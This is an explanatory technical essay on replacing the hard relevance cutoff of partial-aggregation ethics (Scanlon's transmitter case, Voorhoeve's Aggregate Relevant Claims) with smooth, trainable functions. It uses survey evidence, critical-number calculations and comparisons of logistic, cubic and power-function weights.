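# Replacing hard moral cutoffs with smooth functions in trainable allocation objectives

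## The rule to be encoded and why gradient training cannot use it directly

In ethics, aggregation means adding up harms or benefits across different people and letting the totals decide what to do. Partial aggregation limits this adding: many moderate harms can together outweigh one grave harm, but trivial harms never can, however many people suffer them. The view matters to anyone building a system to divide scarce help, such as hospital treatment or emergency response, because the system needs an allocation objective, a function that scores each way of dividing the help. Engineers commonly train such systems by gradient methods, which improve the score through many small adjustments. Under partial aggregation, however, a person's claim to help either counts or does not, and a small adjustment rarely changes which, so the gradient gives little guidance. Designers can replace the cutoff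 with a smooth function, but it will give somewhat different answers about who should get help.

The standard example comes from T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station. His hand is crushed, and he is getting extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him only by shutting down the transmitter for fifteen minutes, which would interrupt a World Cup match with an hour left. His injury will not get worse if they wait. Scanlon holds that they should free him at once, whether a million people are watching or a billion. Bertram (2006) reprinted the passage in *Philosophers and the World Cup* during that year's tournament and doubted, not entirely seriously, that it matches what most people believe.

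Two medical cases distinguish the possible positions more clearly. In *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, Voorhoeve (2015) imagines a health manager who can either save one young adult from fatal appendicitis or prevent N young adults from becoming paraplegic. In the second case, the N young adults would instead each suffer a mild headache for a day. For each case, Voorhoeve asks whether any N is large enough that the manager should let the one person die.

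Under full aggregation, the answer is yes in both cases. Kelleher (2014), in *Relevance and Non-consequentialist Aggregation*, describes it as the view that a large benefit to each of a few people always gives way to a smaller benefit to each of sufficiently many. Utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by total well-being, is the familiar version. Prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to improving the lives of the badly off, leads to the same result, since a finite extra weight only raises the number of headaches required. Without aggregation, the answer is no in both cases, and help goes to whoever has the most at stake. Under partial aggregation, the answer is yes for paraplegia and no for headaches. This view has several names. Tomlin (2017) calls it "limited aggregation" in *On Limited Aggregation*, Brown (2020) writes of the "Close Enough View" in *Is close enough good enough?*, and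 Zhang (2024) defends a version as partial aggregation in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*.

Some evidence suggests that the mixed answer appeals to people other than the philosophers who proposed it. In an online survey of 532 people that Voorhoeve reports, 63.9% said yes for paraplegia and no for headaches, 31.2% said no to both, and only 4.1% gave the fully aggregative answer, yes to both. The respondents were mostly philosophy students at the London School of Economics and subscribers to a philosophers' mailing list, and Voorhoeve thinks people interested in aggregation were probably overrepresented. The survey is still useful to a designer because about 95% rejected the headaches while 68% accepted the paraplegias, which means that the refusal to add up trivial harms was the more widely shared judgment in this group.

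### Aggregate Relevant Claims

The most influential precise version of the view is Aggregate Relevant Claims (ARC), a principle that Voorhoeve (2014) named in *How should we aggregate competing claims?* ARC has five steps.

1. Each person whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help.
2. Claims compete when the allocator cannot satisfy them together.
3. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain from help, and also the worse off the person would be without it.
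4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough in comparison with the strongest claim that competes with it.
5. The allocator adds up the relevant claims that each option would satisfy, at their full strength, and picks the option with the largest total.

Suppose a death has an illustrative strength, or severity, of 1, a case of paraplegia 0.4 and a headache 0.001. Paraplegia is close enough to death to pass step 4, so three cases add up to 1.2 and outweigh one death. Headaches fail step 4, so a million of them add nothing at step 5, though a plain sum would count them as 1,000.

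The rule gives a minor claim exactly zero weight against a sufficiently serious one. *Relevance and Nonbinary Choices* (Mann 2022) distinguishes a reason that is outweighed by a stronger one from a reason that is disabled by some feature of the situation. An outweighed reason keeps its weight, so enough reasons of the same kind could together outweigh the stronger one. A disabled reason has no weight in that choice, although it may have plenty in another. For example, relief from a headache arguably counts for something against saving a finger, but not against saving a life. On this account, an objective that gives headaches a very small weight against a life has the wrong structure, even if it gets every realistic case right.

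Step 4 leaves open how strong is strong enough. Voorhoeve proposes to settle this by asking what a person could permissibly do for themselves. He argues that someone may use their own resources to prevent their own paraplegia, even if a stranger will die for want of those resources, but may not do so to prevent a headache. Of these two claims, only the one to avoid paraplegia is therefore relevant to a life. Brown (2022), in *Aggregation and self-sacrifice*, objects that this test creates a spurious link between favouring aggregation and favouring egoism. The link arises because the more selfishness morality allows, the more claims pass the test and enter the sum. Even if the test survives the objection, it yields an argument about particular ailments rather than a number, which a designer still has to choose.

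Voorhoeve states ARC only for choices under certainty in which the claims on any one side are either all relevant or all irrelevant, and critics have shown that it can produce cycles once there are three options.

### Dropping small claims and ranking large ones first

Two different rules can keep many headaches from outweighing one person's death, and designers can easily confuse them. Under a relevance cutoff, the allocator ignores claims below some severity θ and trades off all claims above it at finite rates. Under a lexical threshold, harms beyond some point take strict priority, so the allocator considers lesser harms only to break a tie.

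Frances Kamm's sore-throat case, which Tomlin cites, shows how a lexical threshold differs from a relevance cutoff. An allocator can save one person's life, or save another person's life and also cure a third person's sore throat. A lexical threshold favors the second option, because the two lives tie and the sore throat breaks the tie. Kamm holds that the sore throat does not count and neither option is better, which is the result a relevance cutoff gives.

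How much the two rules disagree also depends on where the lexical line sits. If it sits low, just above headaches, and the harms above it can be traded freely against one another, the rules disagree only over ties and over choices where only small harms are at stake. If it sits just below death, they disagree about a great deal. Steuwer, in *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals*, considers a view that gives every death infinite disvalue and finds three faults in it. Two deaths are no worse than one, since both are infinite. No number of slightly lesser harms can outweigh a death. And a person facing paraplegia gets no protection against a crowd of people with headaches. A designer can repair the first fault by counting deaths before anything else, but the other two remain, and they are Steuwer's reason for building his own theory on relevance.

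A relevance cutoff can be absolute or relative. *Healthy Nails versus Long Lives* (Voorhoeve, 2018) discusses a 2006 recommendation by the Dutch Council for Public Health and Health Care against publicly funding treatment for ailments that impose only a small burden on people who are otherwise well. Under this absolute cutoff, such treatment would go unfunded regardless of what else the money could buy. ARC uses a relative cutoff, which changes with the strongest competing claim.

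### The hard objective and its slope

An absolute cutoff is the easier one to write down. Fix θ in advance and minimise

L = Σ sᵢ, the sum running over every person i with sᵢ ≥ θ,

where sᵢ is the severity of the claim that the system leaves unmet for person i. It shrinks as more help reaches that person. An equivalent form is L = Σ sᵢ · H(sᵢ − θ) over everybody, where H is the step function, equal to 0 for negative inputs and 1 otherwise. This already simplifies ARC. If only headaches are at stake, ARC counts them, but L is zero whatever the system does.

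Gradient descent computes how much a tiny change in each adjustable parameter of a system would raise or lower the objective. It then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the objective, and repeats.

The parameters affect L only through the severities, so the gradient depends on the slope of L with respect to each sᵢ. The slope is 1 above the cutoff, which causes no difficulty, but 0 below it. At the cutoff, the slope does not exist because L jumps from 0 to θ.

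Zero slope for small claims fits partial aggregation, which gives them no weight, but the slope stays at zero all the way to the cutoff. If θ = 0.05 and 1,000 people have unmet claims of 0.049, L and its slope are both 0. If a policy change then worsens each claim by 0.002, L jumps from 0 to 51, which the gradient does not predict. In the other direction, if one claim falls from 0.051 to 0.049, L drops by 0.051, but the slope of 1 predicts a drop of only 0.002, about a twenty-fifth of the real gain. Fitting θ to a set of example verdicts is no easier, because a small change in θ leaves L unchanged unless someone's claim is exactly at the cutoff.

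The same obstacle arises in other parts of machine learning. *Globally Optimal Training of Neural Networks with Threshold Activation Functions* (2023) gives it as the reason gradient algorithms cannot directly train networks of on/off units. *SoftJAX & SoftTorch* (Paulus, Geist and colleagues, 2026) lists thresholding among the common operations for which automatic differentiation, the software that computes slopes, returns zero or undefined gradients.

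Flatness alone need not prevent training. The rectified linear unit, x · H(x), is flat for every negative x, yet it is a standard component of trainable neural networks. Its step occurs at x = 0, where the product is zero anyway, so the function has a kink but no jump. L has its step at θ, so it jumps there from 0 to θ. Scoring each person at max(0, s − θ) would remove the jump and keep small claims at exactly zero, but it would distort the trade-offs between claims above θ. With θ = 0.05, it would take 19 claims of severity 0.1 to match one death, where L requires 10. Mann notes that Alec Walen has argued for a related idea in philosophy, that a claim's moral weight may decline gradually as the gap between it and the strongest competing claim grows, and reach zero only at the threshold of irrelevance.

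### Surrogates and the critical number

The usual remedy is to optimise a smooth surrogate in place of the original function. Paulus and colleagues require a "soft surrogate" to be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere, to avoid long stretches of zero slope over the relevant range, and to approach the original function as a softness parameter τ shrinks towards zero.

The second condition raises the moral difficulty, which can be seen in the critical number, N*, the number of small harms that weigh as much in an objective as one large harm. In an unweighted sum, N* for harms of severity s against a death is 1/s, so 1,000 harms of severity 0.001 equal one death, which has severity 1. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), which seeks a measure of harm fit for AI systems, calls summing expected harm over individuals the "obvious" approach and shows that it can give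 counterintuitive answers. Under the hard objective L, N* is 1/s for claims at or above the cutoff θ and infinite below it. With θ = 0.05, N* rises to 20 as severity falls to the cutoff, then jumps to infinity.

Suppose a surrogate scores each person's claim separately, adds the scores, assigns zero to the absence of harm, and slopes upward for small claims so that they produce a gradient in training. That slope gives every small claim a positive score, which makes N* finite. Some number of headaches, perhaps a thousand or a trillion, then outweighs a death, contrary to the anti-aggregative verdict.

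Shrinking τ raises N*, but only up to a point in practice. *Integrated Offline and Online Learning to Solve a Large Class of Scheduling Problems* (2025) replaces a step with an S-shaped curve and reports that a very steep curve matches the step well but has almost no gradient in most places. Near the jump, the gradient becomes very large. *L0-Norm-Based CycleGAN for Unpaired Brain CT-to-MR Synthesis* (2026), a paper on medical images, uses a smooth stand-in whose largest gradient is 0.787 divided by the width of the transition, so halving the width doubles that gradient, and training becomes unstable.

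A designer can use a smooth function without believing that enough headaches outweigh a life. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) warns against confusing the aggregation rules used in training, which are part of a decision procedure, with the standard that makes an outcome right. The standard can stay as strict as ARC while the procedure approximates it, but the designer should explain where the two diverge.

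Designers can choose from three main families of surrogate. Sigmoidal weights multiply each claim by an S-shaped factor that rises from near 0 to near 1 as severity passes the cutoff. Steeply concave transforms give extra well-being less and less weight the better off a person already is, so losses to the worst off dominate the total without any cutoff. Penalty terms leave the ordinary sum in place and penalize letting anyone fall past a limit, with a finite weight relative to everything else.

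## Choosing a harm scale and writing down the required verdicts

Every smooth surrogate departs from the hard rule somewhere, so the designer needs a way to tell acceptable departures from unacceptable ones. Training loss cannot do this because it only measures how well the system scores on the surrogate. The designer has to compare the surrogate with verdicts written down before anyone picks a curve. A designer who writes them afterward may be tempted to treat whatever the trained system does with ten thousand headaches as what partial aggregation requires.

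Four harms are enough to test most surrogates. The severities below are stipulations, and the relevance cutoff θ is 0.1.

| Harm | Severity | Number equal to one death in a plain sum | Counts against a death when θ = 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Lost limb | 0.3 | 3.3 | Yes |
| Broken finger | 0.05 | 20 | No |
| Headache | 0.001 | 1,000 | No |

The objective should give these verdicts:

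1. Enough lost limbs outweigh a death.
2. No number of headaches outweighs a death.
3. Broken fingers are a disputed middle case, and the designer must state which way the objective decides it.
4. When only headaches are at stake, every headache counts in full.

Four lost limbs add up to 1.2, so an auditor can confirm the first verdict with a single test. The second verdict covers every number of headaches, so even a test with a million of them cannot confirm it, and the auditor has to work out N* from the formula. Broken fingers fall below the cutoff, but someone who accepts partial aggregation could reasonably set the cutoff lower, so a surrogate does not fail merely because it gives them a finite N*. The designer should still publish that N*, because a value near 20 would mean that the cutoff has no effect on broken fingers. The fourth verdict rules out the hard objective L as it stands.

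### Whether one ranking can satisfy the verdicts

Verdicts that look reasonable one at a time can be impossible to satisfy together. Sakamoto (2025), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*, proves this for two demands close to the first two verdicts. The first is that some fixed number of people, each gaining a good deal, can always outweigh a smaller loss to one person. The second is that a large gain for the worst-off person outweighs very small losses to any number of well-off people. No transitive ranking can meet both demands if it also ranks one outcome below another whenever everybody is worse off in the first.

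A numerical example shows how the proof works. Suppose there are 201 badly off people and 8,040 well-off people, and the fixed number in the first demand is ten. In each of the first 201 steps, a different badly off person gains 0.3 and every well-off person loses 0.001. By the second demand, none of these steps makes things worse. Each badly off person then goes through four more steps, losing 0.1 in each while ten well-off people who have not yet had a gain receive 0.2 each. By the first demand, none of these 804 steps makes things worse either. Yet everyone ends up worse off, since each badly off person is 0.1 below where they started and each well-off person has lost 0.201 and gained only 0.2.

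This matters for training because an objective that gives each outcome a single score always ranks outcomes transitively. Such an objective cannot meet both demands for every population unless it sometimes fails to prefer an outcome that is better for everyone. ARC avoids this conflict by giving up transitivity, since the relevance of a claim depends on what it competes with. Sakamoto keeps transitivity but gives up the fixed number, requiring only that large gains to some fixed share of the population outweigh one person's small loss, so the number of people needed can grow with the population. A designer could also require the verdicts only for single choices and only at the population sizes the system will face, which the specification should then state.

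### What the severity number measures

Whether someone suffers a loss depends on the default outcome used for comparison. Beckers and colleagues illustrate this with Billy, a healthy man whose organs could save several patients. If the default is that everyone stays in their current state of health, taking the organs harms Billy and leaving him alone harms no one. But leaving him alone harms the patients if the default is that they recover. A claim is what someone stands to lose if not helped, so an allocator of help should use the outcome in which each person gets help as the default. The designer has to apply that default to everyone, including people whose existing service the system might withdraw.

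The scale could instead track how well off people are. Sakamoto proposes such a rule, with a threshold θₚ on the level of well-being. It ranks outcomes by

V = λ Σ (uᵢ − θₚ) + (1 − λ)(1/n) Σ uᵢ,

where uᵢ is person i's well-being, the first sum runs over people below θₚ, and the second runs over all n people. The parameter λ, which may change with n, sets how much extra weight people below the threshold get. With λ = 0.2 and 1,000 people, a unit of well-being has a weight of 0.2008 below the threshold and 0.0008 above it. A headache then lowers V by about 0.00020 if it happens to someone below the threshold. A lost limb lowers V by 0.00024 if it happens to someone who stays above it, which is barely more.

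That may be a defensible way to protect badly off people, but it does not separate headaches from lost limbs, as the running verdicts require. A designer who follows ARC can make severity depend on both the size of the loss and the person's starting position, then apply the cutoff to that severity. In the running cases, everyone is assumed to be in good health if helped, so this complication does not arise.

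The size of a harm also depends on how long it lasts. Health economists often count quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, where one QALY is a year in full health. *How Do People Balance Death against Lesser Burdens?* (Luptakova and Voorhoeve 2023) describes a hypothetical mild ailment that takes away 0.001 QALYs a year from age 20 to 80. A death at 20 takes away 60 QALYs and the ailment 0.06, so standard cost-effectiveness analysis treats 1,000 cases of the ailment as equal to one death. Under a Norwegian proposal that gives the largest burdens three times the weight of small ones, it would take 3,000 cases to equal one death.

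On this lifetime scale, a severity of 0.001 describes a lifelong ailment. A headache that ruined one whole day would take away 1/365 of a QALY, or about 0.00005 of the 60 years. A broken finger at 0.05 would have to take away three years of healthy life. The severities in the running example therefore make sense only as stipulated strengths of claims within one decision. Someone who takes severities from a QALY table needs to choose θ again, because the same ailment can pass or fail depending on the period the scale covers. For example, a condition that lasts one year and removes 0.2 QALYs passes a cutoff of 0.1 on a one-year scale, but on a 60-year scale its severity is 0.003 and it fails.

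A system that makes many decisions also has to track who bears the small losses. If the same person loses 0.001 on each of 100 occasions, the total reaches 0.1, which is large enough to count as a relevant claim. The objective has to include a running total for each person to account for this claim, because each loss is too small to count on its own.

Finally, the designer has to choose between an absolute and a relative cutoff. The Netherlands already uses an absolute one. According to Luptakova and Voorhoeve, its health care institute holds that a burden below 0.1 QALYs a year gives no claim to public money that could pay for life-saving care. Above that cutoff, it accepts a cost of up to €20,000, €50,000 or €80,000 per QALY, depending on the burden. Voorhoeve has argued elsewhere for a threshold that would in many cases be much lower.

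An absolute cutoff needs an extra rule to produce the fourth verdict, such as adding up all claims when none reaches θ. A relative cutoff produces it without an extra rule, because all headaches are equally strong. But if a claim must be at least a tenth as strong as its strongest competitor, a headache is irrelevant to a broken finger (0.001 / 0.05 = 0.02), so no number of headaches outweighs one broken finger. A designer who finds that too strict could lower the required ratio to 0.02, but that would also make broken fingers relevant to a death and so unintentionally settle the disputed middle case.

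### Evidence on whether people aggregate this way

The earlier online survey drew mostly on people with an interest in philosophy. Luptakova and Voorhoeve improved on it by recruiting 389 people in the UK, a sample they describe as sufficiently representative of the population. Each participant compared a programme that cures a fatal autoimmune disorder with one that cures a fungal nail disease, and then with one that cures paraplegia. Participants first said which programme they would fund if each would cure 100 people. Those who chose the fatal disorder then said how many people the other programme would have to cure to be equally worth funding, or that no number would be large enough.

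For nail disease, 71% said that no number was enough. For paraplegia, 13% did. This is the contrast that partial aggregation predicts, but the number of people who fit the view across both questions is smaller:

| Pattern of answers | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Partial aggregation: some number of paraplegias, no number of nail infections | 33% |
| Full aggregation: some number of either | 12% |
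| Priority to the fatal disorder whatever the numbers | 12% |
| None of these | 44% |

The share for partial aggregation is about half what it was in the earlier survey. Most of the difference comes from people who would not put the fatal disorder first even when each programme cured 100 people. Many gave paraplegia equal priority, although they had rated it as less severe. The table excludes from that group anyone who had rated the two conditions within ten points of each other on a 100-point scale. The researchers chose this exclusion after seeing the data, and without it the share for partial aggregation falls to 25%. Partial aggregation was the most common of the recognised views under either count. Varying what participants were told about which treatments the health system already covered had no robust effect on their answers.

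The survey also shows why an objective cannot use severity ratings directly. One participant said that no number of nail infections could outweigh the fatal disorder, but rated the difficulty of living with the nail disease at 9 out of 100 and the fatal disorder at 81. If an objective treated these ratings as severities and added them up, nine nail infections would equal one case of the fatal disorder.

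Some judgments about such cases may come from mental shortcuts. Voorhoeve, Stefánsson and Wallace (2018), in *Similarity and the Trustworthiness of Distributive Judgments*, recruited 82 people in London and asked each of them to make 16 choices about health care three times. In some choices, the two groups faced harms that looked similar, but the groups looked very different in size. According to all the standard theories, it was better to help the smaller group, which was worse off and would gain more in total. Just over 40% of participants appeared to follow a shortcut of ignoring whichever dimension looked similar, and so helped the larger group. This shortcut does not explain the refusal to add up nail infections, since a nail infection and a fatal illness do not look similar. But harms of 0.09 and 0.11 do, which is a reason not to locate θ by asking people to compare them.

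People who refuse to add up small harms may simply be bad at responding to numbers. In *One, Two, Many*, Schumacher, Kesternich and colleagues (2017) had participants decide whether to provide a good that benefited one person and imposed costs on a group of payers, whose size varied. Participants still provided the good when the total cost far exceeded the benefit. Goethe University Frankfurt's announcement of the research, *One, two, many* (2016), reports that up to two thirds of people give similar weight to small and large groups. However, someone who ignored numbers altogether would have refused to trade off paraplegia as well as nail disease in the UK survey, and only 12% of participants refused both and put the fatal disorder first. Partial insensitivity to numbers could still account for some of the 71%.

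None of these experiments establishes where the cutoff should be. Luptakova and Voorhoeve used only three conditions, with nothing comparable to a broken finger between nail disease and paraplegia. *Understanding societal preferences for priority by disease severity in England & Wales*, a study by the health economics research organisation OHE, surveyed 990 people about severity thresholds. They gave priority to conditions at substantially lower severity than England's official rules do. But those thresholds mark where a health gain starts to receive extra weight, and claims below them still count. Sakamoto also leaves the parameters of his rule to future experiments. The evidence so far supports including the first two verdicts in the specification, but the choice of 0.1 over 0.04 is still the designer's.

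### Estimating severity separately from combining it

A system that scores allocations has to estimate how badly each person fares and then combine the estimates. Designers increasingly use a language model for this, which can read a plan and do both in one step, returning a single number. But then nobody can tell whether a headache counted for little because the model rated it mild or because a death was also at stake.

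Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, measured how unstable the combined approach is. They reworded each of 60 travel plans, for groups of two to eight people, in 55 ways without changing the facts. Three language models then scored them. One model, which gave identical scores to identical text, raised a score for a group of three from 3.5 to 5.5 after a rewording that changed only the order in which the travellers were discussed.

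To find out how much of this came from the weighting, they had one model report a satisfaction figure and a weight for each traveller. They then combined the same satisfaction figures using either the model's weights or equal weights. As the groups went from two people to eight, the variance between rewordings grew by 58% with the model's weights and by 20% with equal weights. Shifting weights explained only 2% to 7% of the total variance, but in groups of eight they moved a score by 14% of its typical spread on average. That can reverse the order of two plans with similar scores, and training depends on that order.

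Their remedy, DecompR, sets the weights from the travellers' requirements before the model sees any plan, giving more weight to people whose needs are harder to meet. A separate evaluation then estimates how well the plan serves each traveller. The researchers trained a travel-planning model on these scores and tested it on 650 new tasks:

| Scores used in training | Group utility | Group fairness |
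|---|---|---|
| None (model before this training) | 6.17 | 48.11 |
| One overall judgment | 6.50 | 46.42 |
| DecompR | 7.07 | 49.82 |

Training on overall judgments made the plans more useful but less fair, while DecompR improved both. Zheng and colleagues say that DecompR's advantage grows with the difficulty of the task. Their figures support this for fairness, but its lead in utility over training on overall judgments shrinks from 11% on easy tasks to 6% on hard ones. DecompR also checks facts with software tools, so the training result does not isolate the benefit of fixing the weights. The comparison with identical satisfaction figures is better evidence of that benefit, though it too comes only from travel planning.

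In an objective with a relevance cutoff, the weights depend on severity, so the designer cannot make them all constant but can fix in advance the formula that turns severities into weights. Each severity estimate should then come from an evaluator that is given one person's situation and nothing about the competing claims. Otherwise the system may apply the cutoff twice. If an evaluator lowers a broken finger from 0.05 to 0.01 because someone else is dying, the formula will discount the finger a second time. An auditor can check for this by changing the competing claim and seeing whether the estimate for the finger changes. Estimating severity separately also lets the auditor trace a bad verdict to either a wrong severity or the formula, though it does not make the estimates accurate.

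### The same injury in a hen

Severity is hardest to estimate across species. Suppose a hen loses a leg, and the injury takes up 0.3 of her capacity for suffering and enjoyment, the same fraction as a lost limb does for a human. To place the injury on the common scale, the designer multiplies 0.3 by the hen's welfare range, h, which is the distance between the best and worst states she can experience, as a fraction of the human distance. The severity is 0.3h, which reaches the cutoff of 0.1 only if h is at least one third.

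For example, the hen's injury has a severity of 0.12 if h is 0.4 and 0.06 if h is 0.2. In a plain sum, 10,000 injured hens count for 1,200 or 600, so the disagreement about hens changes their weight by a factor of two. With the absolute cutoff, they count for 1,200 or zero. With a relative cutoff, the disagreement matters less often. At 0.06, the hen's injury is a fifth as severe as a human's lost limb, so it is still relevant in that comparison. It is excluded only when compared with a harm nearly as severe as death.

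If the designer thinks the two values equally likely, the result also depends on whether they average before or after applying the cutoff. Averaging the values first gives h = 0.3 and a severity of 0.09, so the hens count for nothing. Applying the cutoff to each value and then averaging the results gives 0.06 per hen, so 17 injured hens outweigh a human death.

The designer could also test relevance on each animal's own scale, on the grounds that losing a leg is a grave harm to a hen whatever her welfare range. Every such injury then passes the test at 0.3, and the welfare range only affects how much it adds to the total. Lost legs in 17 hens again outweigh a human death if h = 0.2, and nine are enough if h = 0.4. Many people who accept the verdict on human limbs would reject these results, so a specification that covers animals needs its own verdicts about them.

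The choice of time period can matter more than any of this. If severity is measured as a share of 60 years of human life, and the hen has one year left to live, her injury scores 0.3h / 60. Even if a hen could suffer as much as a human (h = 1), the score would be 0.005, far below the cutoff.

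## Sigmoidal relevance weights

Once the severities and verdicts are on paper, the designer can choose the formula that turns each severity into a cost. The simplest repair to the hard objective L, which ignores claims below the cutoff θ, replaces its step with a sigmoid:

h(s) = s · w(s), where w(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s − θ)/τ)).

Here exp(x) means e to the power x. The system minimises the sum of h(s) over everyone with an unmet claim. The relevance weight w(s) is a logistic function that equals 1/2 at the cutoff, approaches 1 above it and approaches 0 below it. The weight rises from 0.12 at 2τ below the cutoff to 0.88 at 2τ above it, so a larger transition width τ makes the change more gradual.

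The formula is already familiar in machine learning. *Meta-Model Structure Selection* (2021) uses the same product of an input and a logistic curve, with slope a and midpoint c corresponding to 1/τ and θ. *Three Decades of Activations* (2024), a survey of functions used inside neural networks, places it in a larger class of functions that multiply an input by a sigmoid. The logistic version is the best known, but others lead to quite different conclusions about headaches.

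### The critical number under a logistic weight

The critical number N* is the cost of a death divided by the cost of the smaller harm. A death is so far above the cutoff that its weight is 1 for practical purposes, which leaves

N* = (1 + exp((θ − s)/τ)) / s.

For a claim several widths below the cutoff, the 1 hardly matters, and N* is close to exp((θ − s)/τ) / s. A plain sum would also give the factor 1/s. The weight adds the exponential factor, which provides the extra protection and grows very fast as τ shrinks.

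A headache of severity 0.001 lies 0.099 below the cutoff θ = 0.1. At τ = 0.02, the exponent is 0.099/0.02 = 4.95 and the exponential is about 141, which raises N* from the plain sum's 1,000 to about 142,000; halving τ would square the exponential.

| τ | Headaches equal to one death | Broken fingers equal to one death | Peak marginal weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 142,000 | 264 | 1.9 |
| 0.01 | 20 million | 3,000 | 3.1 |
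| 0.0062 | 8.6 billion | 64,000 | 4.6 |

The τ in the last row is chosen to make N* 8.6 billion, slightly more than the number of people alive, so a headache for every person on Earth would not outweigh one death. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Lexical priority in practice* distinguishes views that give strict priority in theory from views that give it only in practice. A view with a very large finite N* gives strict priority only in practice. In theory it is still fully aggregative, which Kelleher calls thoroughgoing aggregation.

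Headaches are also an easy test to pass. A claim of severity 0.01, perhaps a mild sprain, is a tenth of the cutoff, and most people would consider it irrelevant next to a death. At τ = 0.0062, its N* is about 200 million, so sprains in one large country could outweigh a death. An auditor who checks only the four harms in the running example will miss this because none of them falls between 0.001 and 0.05.

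### The peak in marginal weight

Marginal weight is how much the objective changes when one person's severity changes slightly. Differentiating h gives

h′(s) = w(s) + s · w(s)(1 − w(s)) / τ.

The first term is the weight the claim already has. The second arises because changing the severity also changes the weight. This second term is negligible for headaches, where w is near 0, and for deaths, where 1 − w is near 0. Near the cutoff, w(1 − w) is close to 1/4, so the marginal weight peaks at roughly 1/2 + θ/(4τ). At τ = 0.0062, the exact maximum is 4.6, at a severity of 0.1015, compared with a marginal weight of 1 for a death.

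Reducing one person's claim from 0.105 to 0.095 lowers this objective by 0.043, while reducing a dying person's claim from 1 to 0.99 lowers it by 0.010, even though severity falls by the same amount in both cases. The objective therefore rewards moving people across the cutoff more than giving the same relief to people who are much worse off, and an optimiser can exploit this.

Multiplying an input by a logistic curve always makes the slope overshoot 1 somewhere. *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) studies the standard version, with its midpoint at zero, and gives the maximum slope as about 1.1. Moving the midpoint up to θ makes the overshoot much larger. The weighted severity stays near zero below the cutoff while severity itself keeps rising, so it then has to climb almost to the full severity within a few widths of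 the cutoff, whereas the hard objective makes that climb in a single jump.

Greater protection therefore brings greater distortion. For harms far below the cutoff, combining the two approximations gives a peak of about 1/2 + ¼ ln(s · N*). Each tenfold increase in the number of headaches that a death can outweigh adds about 0.6 to the peak. Moving θ does not help much, because a higher cutoff allows a wider transition but also leaves more severity to make up. A designer who wants both a large N* for headaches and a low peak needs a different curve.

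### Other shapes for the weight

The SoftJAX and SoftTorch libraries by Paulus and colleagues include several soft comparisons, each of which replaces the test "is s greater than θ?" with a number between 0 and 1. One is the logistic curve. The others follow a straight line, a cubic or a quintic across a band around the cutoff, and are exactly 0 below the band and exactly 1 above it.

The table compares the logistic with the cubic, with a logistic curve in the logarithm of severity, and with a power function that has no cutoff.

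| Cost of a claim | Headaches equal to one death | Broken fingers | Lost limbs | Peak marginal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum, s | 1,000 | 20 | 3.3 | 1 |
| Logistic weight, τ = 0.0062 | 8.6 billion | 64,000 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| Logistic weight in log severity, s⁴/(s⁴ + θ⁴) | 100 billion | 340 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| Cubic step, 0 up to 0.05 and 1 from 0.15 | No number | No number | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Power function, s³ | 1 billion | 8,000 | 37 | 3 |

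Under all three weights, four lost limbs are enough to outweigh a death, so the first verdict holds at nearly its original rate. Under the power function, it takes 38 lost limbs to outweigh a death, yet fewer headaches are enough than under any of the weights. Because the power function has no cutoff, it can shrink small claims only by also shrinking every other claim less severe than death. Its marginal weight peaks at death, unlike that of the other three, and drops to 0.27 for a lost limb. The power function may suit a designer who wants strong priority for the gravest claims, but it does not express partial aggregation.

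The log-severity weight depends on the ratio of a claim to the cutoff, whereas the ordinary logistic weight depends on the difference. A headache is a hundredth of the cutoff, so its weight is about (1/100)⁴, or one in a hundred million. A broken finger is half the cutoff, so its weight is 1/(1 + 2⁴) = 1/17, which raises N* only from 20 to 340. For an exponent k, the peak marginal weight is (k + 1)²/(4k), or 25/16 when k is 4. The peak is low because the transition spans a much wider range of severities than with the ordinary logistic.

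That wide transition also has drawbacks. A sprain at 0.01 has an N* of one million, far below the logistic's 200 million. The weight also distorts choices among minor ailments. Far below the cutoff, a harm's contribution to the objective rises with the fifth power of its severity, so preventing one headache of 0.002 counts as much as preventing 32 headaches of 0.001. The equivalent number is 2.35 under the ordinary logistic at τ = 0.0062 and 2 in a plain sum. The fourth verdict requires every headache to count in full when only headaches are at stake, so the log-severity weight seriously violates it whenever the headaches differ in severity.

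The cubic step has no long tail. With u = (s − θ)/0.05, the weight inside the band is 1/2 + 3u/4 − u³/4, and both the weight and its slope are continuous at the edges. The cost has to rise from 0 to 0.15 while severity rises by 0.1, so the peak slope of the cost is at least 1.5 for any curve with these edges. The peak is 2.3 for the cubic, 2.5 for the straight-line weight and 2.6 for the quintic over the same band, so the smoothest of these polynomials distorts the most by this measure.

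The software's softness setting could change these results without the designer noticing. The libraries stretch the polynomial bands to match the logistic, so a setting of τ produces a band from 5τ below the cutoff to 5τ above it. To get the band in the table, the designer has to enter 0.01. Entering 0.05 would produce a band from −0.15 to 0.35. A headache would then have a weight of 0.22, and about 4,600 headaches would equal a death.

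The second detail is that the weight in the cost h multiplies the severity s, which is never negative. The libraries soften max(0, x) in two ways, either by multiplying x by a soft step or by integrating the soft step. Applying the first method to max(0, s − θ) would multiply the soft step by s − θ instead, which is negative for every claim below the cutoff. At τ = 0.0062, the resulting cost falls to about −0.0017 at a severity of 0.092, so the objective would rank leaving someone with that claim above leaving them with none. The integrated version avoids negative costs, and its marginal weight never exceeds 1. But it effectively subtracts θ from every relevant claim, which raises N* to 4.5 for a lost limb and from 6.7 to 18 for a claim of 0.15.

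### Smoothness and verdicts about any number

The second verdict holds that no number of headaches outweighs a death. The logistic curve is infinitely differentiable but violates this verdict. The cubic step satisfies it, though its second derivative is discontinuous and only its first is continuous. An infinitely differentiable step that is exactly zero below the band, and so also satisfies the verdict, can be built from the function equal to exp(−1/x) for positive x and to 0 otherwise.

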